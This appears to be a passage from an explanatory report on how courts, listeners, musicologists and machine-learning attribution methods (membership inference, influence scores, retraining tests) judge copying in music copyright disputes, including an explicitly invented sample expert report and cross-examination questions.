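The choice of cut-off makes some of these results look better than they are. When researchers choose the cut-off that scores best on a set of cases, the score can't fall below the figure in the third column, because a cut-off above or below every pair's similarity gives the same answer for every case. In the pilot, two quite different programs each agreed with the courts in 12 of 17 cases. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their choice of cut-off inflated this result, and put the probability of doing at least as well by chance at 26%.

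They later applied two older PMI cut-offs to the 40 cases, and agreement fell from 75% to 68% with one and 70% with the other. Some of the 40 cases had been used to set those cut-offs, so agreement might be lower still on new cases.

Small decisions about how to transcribe the notes also matter. While preparing the pilot, Yuan and colleagues found that several transcriptions from the earlier studies didn't match the recordings or covered only half of the passage. In the new analysis, PMI's classification changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in three. One of the two improvements, a case against Michael Bolton, had a PMI of 47% and counted as infringement only because the cut-off had also changed, from 50% to 46.8%.

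The choice of cases also affects the results. According to Yuan and colleagues, Delfina Malandrino's group tested several programs on 50 famous melodic plagiarism cases in 2022, and the best agreed with up to 88 to 90% of the decisions. *A computational intelligence text-based detection system of music plagiarism* (De Prisco, Malandrino and Zaccagnino, 2017) reported an accuracy of 96.4% on a large set of "ascertained plagiarisms". A set of plagiarisms can show how many a program catches, but measuring how often it wrongly flags a song requires similar songs that nobody copied.

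*Singing from the same sheet* (Müllensiefen and Cason, 2012) describes a follow-up with 19 American and Commonwealth cases and 37 listeners. A program that weights motifs by rarity agreed with the courts about as well as the listeners did as a group. This agreement makes the program a reasonable substitute for a panel of listeners, but it is weak evidence of whether either can recognize copying.

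### The same notes in a different performance

American law gives a composition and a recording of it separate copyrights. In a dispute about the composition, jurors are supposed to ignore the singer, the instruments and the tempo, but most can't read music, so they have to judge from a performance. In 2011, Jamie Lund, a law professor at St. Mary's University, tested whether the performance affects their verdict.

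Lund took two pairs of songs from real lawsuits. One group of participants heard both songs in a pair with the same tempo, key, instruments and style, while another group heard the same compositions in performances that differed from each other. The first pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and the older "One of Those Love Songs". Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, reports that 86% of participants found the two songs substantially similar when the performances were alike, and 85% found them not substantially similar when the performances differed.

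The second pair was "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", which a jury had found similar in a real trial. The performance made a smaller but still significant difference. *Music Copyright Project*, a web page about the experiment, suggests there is less room for manipulation when two compositions are nearly identical. Jotwell says the order of the songs or other features of the experiment could also explain the smaller effect. Two pairs are too few to show how often a performance would change a verdict, but the first result is too large to dismiss easily.

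Lund's results can be reconciled with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose best predictor of the rulings was similarity ratings from people who heard the full recordings. If jurors respond to the performance, listeners who hear the same recordings are likely to respond the same way and agree with the jury more often, but some of that agreement would come from both groups making the same mistake. Recordings can also help for a legitimate reason, because some of the 40 disputes concerned lyrics, rhythm or sound as well as melody.

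The disputed track has different words, chords and instruments from the 2015 song, so jurors who heard both recordings might underestimate how much of the melody the songs share. The developer's lawyers would therefore have reason to play the recordings, and the songwriter's lawyers would have reason to ask for the melodies to be played on a piano.

### Experts in front of mock jurors

An expert might correct such mistakes by pointing out which similarities matter. In *Do Experts Matter?*, Lee and Moshirnia (2022) tested this with a simulated music copyright lawsuit. When each side presented its own musicologist, the testimony had little or no effect on the mock jurors, but a single court-appointed expert had a significant effect on jurors without musical training.

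Lee and Moshirnia consider several reforms, including more court-appointed experts and a ban on musicologists' testimony. They also point out that the need to hire an expert is hardest on little-known musicians, who may not be able to afford one. For the songwriter, the result means an expensive expert report could help get the case to a jury but then make little difference to the verdict.

The experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy. Jurors may have ignored the opposing experts because they couldn't tell which one was right. They might have followed the court-appointed expert just as readily if that expert had been wrong, and at a real trial there might be nobody to point out the error.

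Testimony could also change what jurors hear. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia describe another experiment, which tests whether people are more likely to find two works substantially similar after learning what the alleged similarities are. They expect this effect. If they are right, an expert's list of matching notes would help create the impression that ordinary listeners are supposed to form for themselves.

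In *Forensic Musicology*, Begault, Heise and Peltier (2014) write that the field has "no stated methodology" for reaching an objective conclusion, and call opinions that rest only on an expert's "golden ear" pseudo-scientific. They propose that examiners work through fixed categories, such as melody, rhythm, vocal tone and recording technique, so that others can repeat the analysis. A common procedure should make experts more consistent and reduce bias, but experts who follow the same steps can still reach the same wrong answer.

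### What a ruling leaves unknown

The studies of listeners and programs use the court's ruling as the correct answer, but a ruling often doesn't show whether anyone copied. A songwriter can copy and still win because the shared material is unprotected. The Led Zeppelin verdict left open whether the band had taken anything from "Taurus". When a court does find copying, as with George Harrison, it usually infers this from the songwriter's access to the earlier song and the similarity between the two, so a listener who agrees with the ruling has only confirmed that the songs sound alike.

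The rate of agreement can't show how accurate either side is. Suppose that a listener is right about copying with probability $a$, a court is right with probability $b$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

Courts and listeners would agree 58% of the time, close to the rate Yuan and colleagues found, if courts were always right and listeners were right 58% of the time. They would also agree that often if both were right 70% of the time, or only 30%, and made their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as Lund's experiment suggests, even more combinations are possible.

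In the pilot, people who heard only the melodies gave two disputed pairs of songs the same average similarity rating, 4.35 out of 5. One pair, from a Japanese dispute, was "Hachigatsu no Rainy" and "M.A.K.E.", whose melodies were identical. The publisher admitted infringement and fired the songwriter. The other pair was a song by Ray Repp and Andrew Lloyd Webber's "Phantom Song", and Lloyd Webber won that dispute. Yuan and colleagues explain that he was extremely unlikely to have known the earlier song. If so, coincidence or a shared source made two melodies sound as similar to listeners as admitted copying did.

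PMI has the same difficulty with *Selle v. Gibb*. The Bee Gees' song and Selle's had a PMI of 63%, higher than the 58% for "My Sweet Lord" and "He's So Fine". The studies count the Bee Gees' win as an error for PMI, although the program may have measured the similarity correctly. The deciding issue was whether the Bee Gees had access to Selle's song, which PMI doesn't measure.

Some rulings may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared the "signature phrase" that the Gaye family's expert had emphasized in "Blurred Lines" and "Got to Give It Up". The two versions had a PMI of 45%, not significantly more than expected from random melodies in the same scales. The jury had found infringement, so a program that found none would be marked wrong when scored against the verdict. But the family's claim didn't rest on this phrase alone, so the low PMI doesn't prove that the jury was wrong.

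The cases that reach a ruling are also unusually difficult, because the two sides usually settle when copying is obvious and the plaintiff usually drops a hopeless claim. Agreement with the courts may therefore be lower than it would be across all disputes. The Japanese case was an exception because the two sides settled it without a ruling.

The pilot included some pairs that were almost certainly not copies. Yuan and colleagues matched each defendant's song with a random plaintiff's song from another case, and the listeners rejected nearly all of these pairs. This was an easy test because two random songs rarely sound alike. It doesn't show whether listeners could reject similar songs written independently.

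### Testing experts on songs of known origin

No published study appears to have tested forensic musicologists on pairs of songs whose origin the researchers knew, so nobody can say how often these experts find copying where there was none. Firearm examiners have taken such tests, which produced the false-match rates given in the section on membership inference.

Yuan and colleagues suggest using collections of cover songs, or altering songs to create pairs with a known amount of copying. Both would provide reliable examples of copying, but covers are usually much easier to recognize than disputed songs. *Music Plagiarism Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes the data developers use to test their programs as "often far from the actual plagiarism". These collections also lack the most important comparison, similar songs by composers who didn't copy.

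A better test could use newly written songs:

1. Researchers commission a set of songs and keep them unreleased, so that nobody outside the experiment can have heard them.
2. They recruit other songwriters, give them all the same brief, and flip a coin to decide who hears one of the unreleased songs. They ask those who hear it to rework it into a song of their own and hide the borrowing.
3. They also give some pairs of songwriters the same old folk tune to work from, without letting either hear the other's song.
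4. They select copied and independent pairs that are about equally similar. Otherwise an expert could do well by calling every similar pair a copy.
5. Musicologists examine the pairs without knowing how many are copies, and state how probable copying is for each.

The fourth step would take the most work, because close matches between independent songs are rare. Researchers would have to compare many songs to find enough matches.

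The results would measure musicologists' true-positive and false-positive rates. If they detected 80% of the copies and mistook 20% of the independent songs for copies, their verdict of copying would have a likelihood ratio of 4. Researchers should report the pairs with a shared folk tune separately, since an expert who is good at ruling out coincidence may still be bad at recognizing a common source.

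A small test could easily make experts look better than they are. If they made no false accusations in $n$ independent pairs, the highest false-positive rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, would be

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 14% for 20 pairs and 1% for 300. The calculation treats the pairs as independent trials, so having many experts judge the same 20 pairs would not replace a larger set of songs.

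Subconscious copying is harder to test. Researchers could play the unreleased song to some songwriters weeks before they start writing, without telling them why. If their songs resemble it more than songs by people who never heard it do, hearing it had an effect on average. This experiment would be the closest human equivalent of retraining a model without one song. But it wouldn't show which songwriters had copied, because some would have written the same melody anyway.

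Researchers could more easily get tracks with known sources from music generators, because they can control what a model trains on. Yu and Liu have already recorded which clips they used to fine-tune each of their generators. Researchers could ask musicologists to match the generated tracks to those clips, a task on which Yu and Liu tested four encoders. The researchers would also need similar tracks from generators that never trained on the clips, to measure how often experts mistakenly identify a clip as a source.

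## What an expert could tell a court

American judges have to decide whether to let musicologists testify about copying, even though nobody has measured how often musicologists wrongly find it. A computer scientist who presents an attribution score in federal court has to pass the same test, Federal Rule of Evidence 702.

### The test for expert testimony

Rule 702 allows a qualified expert to give an opinion on four conditions:

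1. The testimony will help the judge or jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Since 2023, the text has also stated that the side offering the expert must show that each condition is more likely met than not. The standard was older, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules for the federal courts, explains that many judges had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe. A judge who doubts that a method is reliable is now supposed to keep it from the jury.

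The Supreme Court gave judges some guidance on reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) lists five things a judge may consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, whether it has standards and controls, and whether scientists generally accept it. Judges have wide discretion and may use other factors for other kinds of expertise.

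In 2016, a council of scientists that advised President Obama distinguished between two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate under conditions like those of its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner used it properly in the case. Skene (2018), in *Up to the Courts*, matches these to the third and fourth conditions of Rule 702. Careful use can't make up for a lack of evidence that a method is accurate, and an accurate method can still be misused. For example, an influence function could be accurate for music generators in general, but an expert could still get a worthless score by running it on the wrong version of the generator.

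The council wanted more than one good study before it would call a method valid. It found only one for firearm identification, with an estimated error rate of 1 in 66, and judged one study insufficient. Prosecutors, the FBI and several associations of forensic examiners objected, and some argued that training and experience can also show that a method is reliable. Skene answers that experience makes people more accurate only when they find out about their mistakes. A mechanic who wrongly blames the fuel pump finds out when the car still won't start, but a musicologist who wrongly concludes that someone copied usually never does, because the verdict doesn't show whether anyone copied.

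Judges still often leave such doubts to the jury. In the reggaeton case, each side accused the other's musicologists of filtering out too much or too little commonplace material. Loeb & Loeb report that in July 2026 the judge kept most of the testimony because these disputes "bear on the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility". A judge can properly say that after finding the methods reliable, but the 2023 amendment responded to judges who said it before doing so. The judge in the reggaeton case also excluded one expert's technical analysis of the audio files because it raised a new theory too late. Attribution experts could easily make the same mistake, since they may have to wait for the developer's files before they can run their calculations.

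### Machine output without an expert

A songwriter who can't afford an expert might want to give the judge a similarity report from a website. The Advisory Committee gives a very similar example, a program that compares two works of art. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the program's output, but it doesn't clearly apply if a party submits the output directly or through a witness who only ran the program.

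The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close that gap by applying the conditions of Rule 702 to such output. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later it rewrote the rule instead of recommending it. The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and it also requires advance notice to the other side.

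The rule's prospects are poor. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers it redundant and that the committee planned a small conference for autumn 2026 to gather more views. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, the clearest way to get an attribution score before a jury is through an expert who can defend it under Rule 702.

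### Whether an expert may say that copying occurred

Alfred Yen, a law professor at Boston College, thinks courts should stop admitting musicologists' opinions on whether a defendant copied, because those opinions are too unreliable. Yen (2024), in *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation*, accepts that musicologists can identify similarities and help jurors understand whether those similarities suggest copying. The restriction would apply to both sides, so a defense expert couldn't testify that a song was an independent creation.

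Buccafusco and Tushnet (2023), in *Of Bass Notes and Base Rates*, give a statistical reason for a similar limit. As with membership tests, the value of a positive finding depends on the prior probability, which judges often overlook. They describe a study that asked judges about barrels of flour in a warehouse. Workers mishandle one barrel in 1,000, and a barrel breaks loose 90% of the time if they mishandle it and 1% of the time if they don't. The chance that a loose barrel was mishandled is only about 8%, but 40% of the judges put it between 76% and 100%. For songs, the equivalent of the mishandling rate is how often songwriters copy, which nobody knows. The other two rates are also mostly unknown. Buccafusco and Tushnet would let musicologists testify about how rare a shared feature is but not about how probable copying is.

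The best reply is that copyright law provides for the opinion Yen wants to exclude. Courts define striking similarity as similarity that only copying can explain. According to *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*, the jury may infer access if a qualified expert testifies to such a similarity. An expert who isn't allowed to rule out coincidence can't give that testimony. Courts also don't exclude an opinion just because it draws a conclusion on a question the jury must decide. In 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to exclude an expert merely for drawing a conclusion about the breadth of the copying in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a case about copying legal summaries to train a search tool.

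Courts want experts to say whether a song was copied, but that doesn't make the experts' opinions accurate. The expert in *Selle v. Gibb* gave such an opinion despite the lack of evidence that the defendants had access to the song. Musicologists would do better to give a likelihood ratio, if they have counts to support one, and leave the probability of copying to the jury.

Some judges already set a similar limit in criminal cases. They let fingerprint and firearm examiners describe similarities but not say how likely it is that samples so similar came from different sources. Skene reports the objection that jurors then make their own assumptions about that likelihood. In a study Koehler describes, people assumed that forensic examiners rarely err, with median guesses ranging from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. A musicologist who says nothing about error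 rates may therefore leave jurors thinking that errors almost never happen, so the expert should tell them that nobody has measured the rate.

### The four kinds of evidence compared

The table applies the *Daubert* factors to the main kinds of evidence about a disputed track. Its last row concerns validity as applied.

| Factor | Forensic musicology | Membership inference | Influence scores | Random marks or long verbatim output |
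|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Against court rulings, not songs of known origin | On models whose training data researchers control | By retraining, mostly with small models or fine-tuning | Marks in several language models; verbatim output in many extraction studies |
| Error rate | Unknown | Measured for those models; unknown for a closed commercial one | No established rate for single items | Provable limit for marks; very low but inexact for long, unpredictable passages |
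| Standards | Customary steps, none compulsory | Controls and thresholds differ between studies | Settings can change the ranking | A dated random draw; short prompts that don't contain the answer |
| Peer review | Some, but little on accuracy | Extensive | Extensive | Some |
| Acceptance | Long accepted in court | Disputed as proof of training | Common in research, disputed as a basis for payment | Accepted by leading critics of membership inference |
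| What has to hold in the case | The expert searched for earlier sources | The controls resemble the disputed item | The method works on this generator and for single songs | The mark or passage didn't spread through other sources |

Random marks do best on error rates, but the 2015 song contains none. Verbatim output is less informative about a track that shares only a melody with the song.

Ertan and colleagues argue that a membership inference test is reliable evidence only if it also works when a developer has reworded the training text. Failing this standard is a reason to distrust a test's negative results, but not its positive ones.

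For a track that is not a near-copy, an expert must mostly choose between influence scores and musicology. Researchers can test influence scores by removing songs and retraining the model, whereas musicologists have no such check on their judgments. But researchers have seldom run these tests at the scale of a commercial generator, and they usually remove groups of items instead of one. The scientists' council required that a method be shown to be accurate "under conditions appropriate to its intended use", and accuracy on a small model doesn't establish that.

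Musicology has a weaker record, but courts accept it more readily. A New York federal judge found in 2007 that testimony based on a musicologist's report would meet Rule 702, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Music Report Meets Rule 702 Requirements* (2007). Judges do reject some witnesses. Expert Witness Profiler's *Relying on Personal Intuition Is Not a Valid Methodology* describes one with long experience in the Latin music business who used the terms "tonic" and "diatonic" in a report but declined to define them. The court faulted the witness for lacking training and a method of comparison. A trained musicologist who transcribes and compares the songs would pass on both counts, even without evidence of how often such comparisons lead to the right answer.

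If courts apply the *Daubert* factors loosely, they can even favor the untested method. An opposing lawyer can cite the poor correlations from retraining studies to challenge an influence score, but has no equivalent figures for challenging a musicologist. Years of acceptance by judges are no substitute for those figures. Skene retells a story from Judge Jed Rakoff about a firearm examiner who claimed an error rate of zero because every case he had testified in had ended in a conviction. If attribution fails for large generators and courts turn to other methods, as Grimmelmann expects, they shouldn't assume that musicology is more accurate because it is more familiar.

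Judges who treat both kinds of expert consistently would let them testify within the limits of what they have shown. The musicologist can say what the songs have in common and how rare it is, and the computer scientist can report what happened when models were trained without the song. Neither has a tested method for deciding whether a particular track came from a particular song.

### What courts have ruled so far

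No court appears to have ruled on whether influence scores or other attribution scores are admissible. The nearest dispute is in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a California suit by book authors against Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. The plaintiffs' expert used a language model to help judge whether the defendants' model had memorized the plaintiffs' works. The defendants say the expert merely prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude the expert's opinion (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

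On December 18, 2026, Judge Charles Breyer will hear motions to exclude two witnesses, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). A ruling could show how strictly judges examine software that one AI system uses to evaluate another. It wouldn't settle whether judges should accept a leave-one-out estimate, because memorization concerns whether a model reproduces its training data, not how the model would change if an example were removed.

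Other courts have managed without attribution scores. In *Ross*, the judge compared the texts himself and found copying of 2,243 of the 2,830 legal summaries at issue, as Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports. In their suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, news publishers emphasize 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both counts could be right, since the first concerns membership in the training data and the second concerns what ordinary users receive.

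### A report on one disputed track

Suppose the songwriter sues, and the court orders the developer to disclose the generator's weights, its training data and the log of the disputed track. The songwriter needs two experts, because few people are qualified in both musicology and machine learning. The court may restrict who can serve as the machine learning expert. Artists suing the image company Stability AI wanted to show its confidential code to a University of Chicago researcher who builds tools against AI training. The company objected that the researcher was in effect a competitor, and the court refused access, according to Internet Cases' *Court bars expert from accessing AI source code*.

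All the findings that follow are invented.

**Membership.** The developer's records show that this version of the generator was trained on three million recordings. Fingerprinting finds two copies of the 2015 recording among them, which is close to conclusive evidence that it was in the training data. A wider search finds nine covers and live versions, and four recordings of an old folk tune with a similar opening. If the expert earlier ran a membership test that gave a likelihood ratio of about 4, the report should disclose it, although it no longer adds anything.

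**Resemblance.** The track matches all 24 notes of the chorus melody in pitch and rhythm. The folk tune shares the first 12, so the musicologist looks for the last 12 in 10,000 earlier songs and finds them in none. If those songs are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that the passage occurs by coincidence in at most about 3 songs in 10,000.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the songwriter found the track. If the generator has made 10 million tracks, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow up to 3,000 coincidental matches, and a fan could have come across one of them. The log shows that the user asked for "an upbeat song about leaving home" and supplied no lyrics or audio, so the melody didn't come from the prompt.

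**Reproduction.** The expert prompts the generator 1,000 times with the two bars before the chorus, which contain none of the chorus melody. In 12 of those attempts, the generator continues with all 24 notes. The same procedure never produces the right chorus for 50 comparable songs outside the training data, so the false-positive rate is at most about 6% at 95% confidence. The last 12 notes also rule out the folk tune as the only source. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward, so the expert's report should give the prompts and the number of attempts.

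**Dependence.** An influence function ranks the 2015 recording 40th out of three million. In a retraining check on a much smaller model, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. If the same correlation held for single songs in the full generator, the score would reduce the uncertainty about this song's effect by only about 5%. The rank belongs in the report, but jurors could easily give it too much weight.

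The experts then train 50 small models of the same type, ten on a reduced dataset and ten after each of four removals from it. The track's log-probability has a standard deviation of 2 between runs on the same data.

| Removed before training | Average drop in the track's log-probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies of the 2015 recording | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.1 |
| All 11 recordings of the song | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
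| The four folk recordings | 0.4 | −1.5 to 2.3 |
| 11 random songs | 0.1 | −1.8 to 2.0 |

Removing every version of the song makes the track roughly 20 times less probable, though the interval runs from 3 to about 130 times. Removing only the original has no detectable effect. The small models therefore depend on the song, but not noticeably on the original recording. The effect might be smaller in the full generator because it trained on more music.

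The experts could word their findings like this:

| Claim | Strength of the evidence | Justified wording | Wording that oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly conclusive | "The training data contained two copies of the 2015 recording and nine other versions of the song." | "The generator learned the chorus from the 2015 recording." |
| Resemblance | Conclusive that the melodies match; moderate against coincidence | "All 24 notes match, and I found the last 12 in none of 10,000 earlier songs." | "This can't be a coincidence." |
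| Reproduction | Strong | "The generator continued with the full chorus melody in 12 of 1,000 attempts." | "The disputed track is therefore a copy." |
| Dependence | Strong for the small models, moderate for the generator | "Small models trained without any version of the song were less likely to produce this track. I have not tested this on the full generator." | "The track would not exist without this song", or "The song contributed 12% of the track." |

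The findings support one another, but the experts shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios as if the findings were independent. A generator that has memorized the chorus is also more likely to produce a matching track and to depend on the song, so multiplying would count much of the same evidence several times.

On Yen's reasoning, the computer scientist should also not say that the generator copied the song, because the court must decide whether the shared melody is protected expression and whether the track takes too much of it. The developer's expert could also go too far by saying that the track drew nothing from the song because removing the recording changed nothing. That would be wrong here, since removing all 11 versions changed a great deal.

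### Questions for the opposing expert

Mock jurors in Lee and Moshirnia's experiment were barely affected by opposing musicologists, so a lawyer may achieve more by challenging an expert's method before trial. In the Sam Smith case, the owner of "Dancing With Strangers" has asked the court to strike the defense musicologists' opinions under Rule 702, calling their methods "illegitimate", in the *Sound and Color v Sam Smith joint brief* (2026). Questions like these would test either side's expert more precisely:

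1. How did your client find this track, and how many others did anyone listen to first?
2. Did you choose the passage and the features to compare before you searched earlier music or afterwards?
3. Which older sources share the melody, and are any of them in the training data?
4. When you have found copying in the past, how did you learn whether you were right?
5. Did you examine the same version of the generator that made the track?
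6. How many prompts did you try, and did any contain part of the melody or lyrics?
7. How many attribution methods and settings did you run, and where did the others rank this song?
8. Does the song also score high for tracks that sound nothing like it?
9. What score does your method give to similar songs that were never in the training data?
10. Has anyone checked this method by retraining a generator of this size, and did they remove single songs or large groups?
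11. When you removed the song, did you also remove its covers, and how much does the result vary between training runs?
12. What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion?
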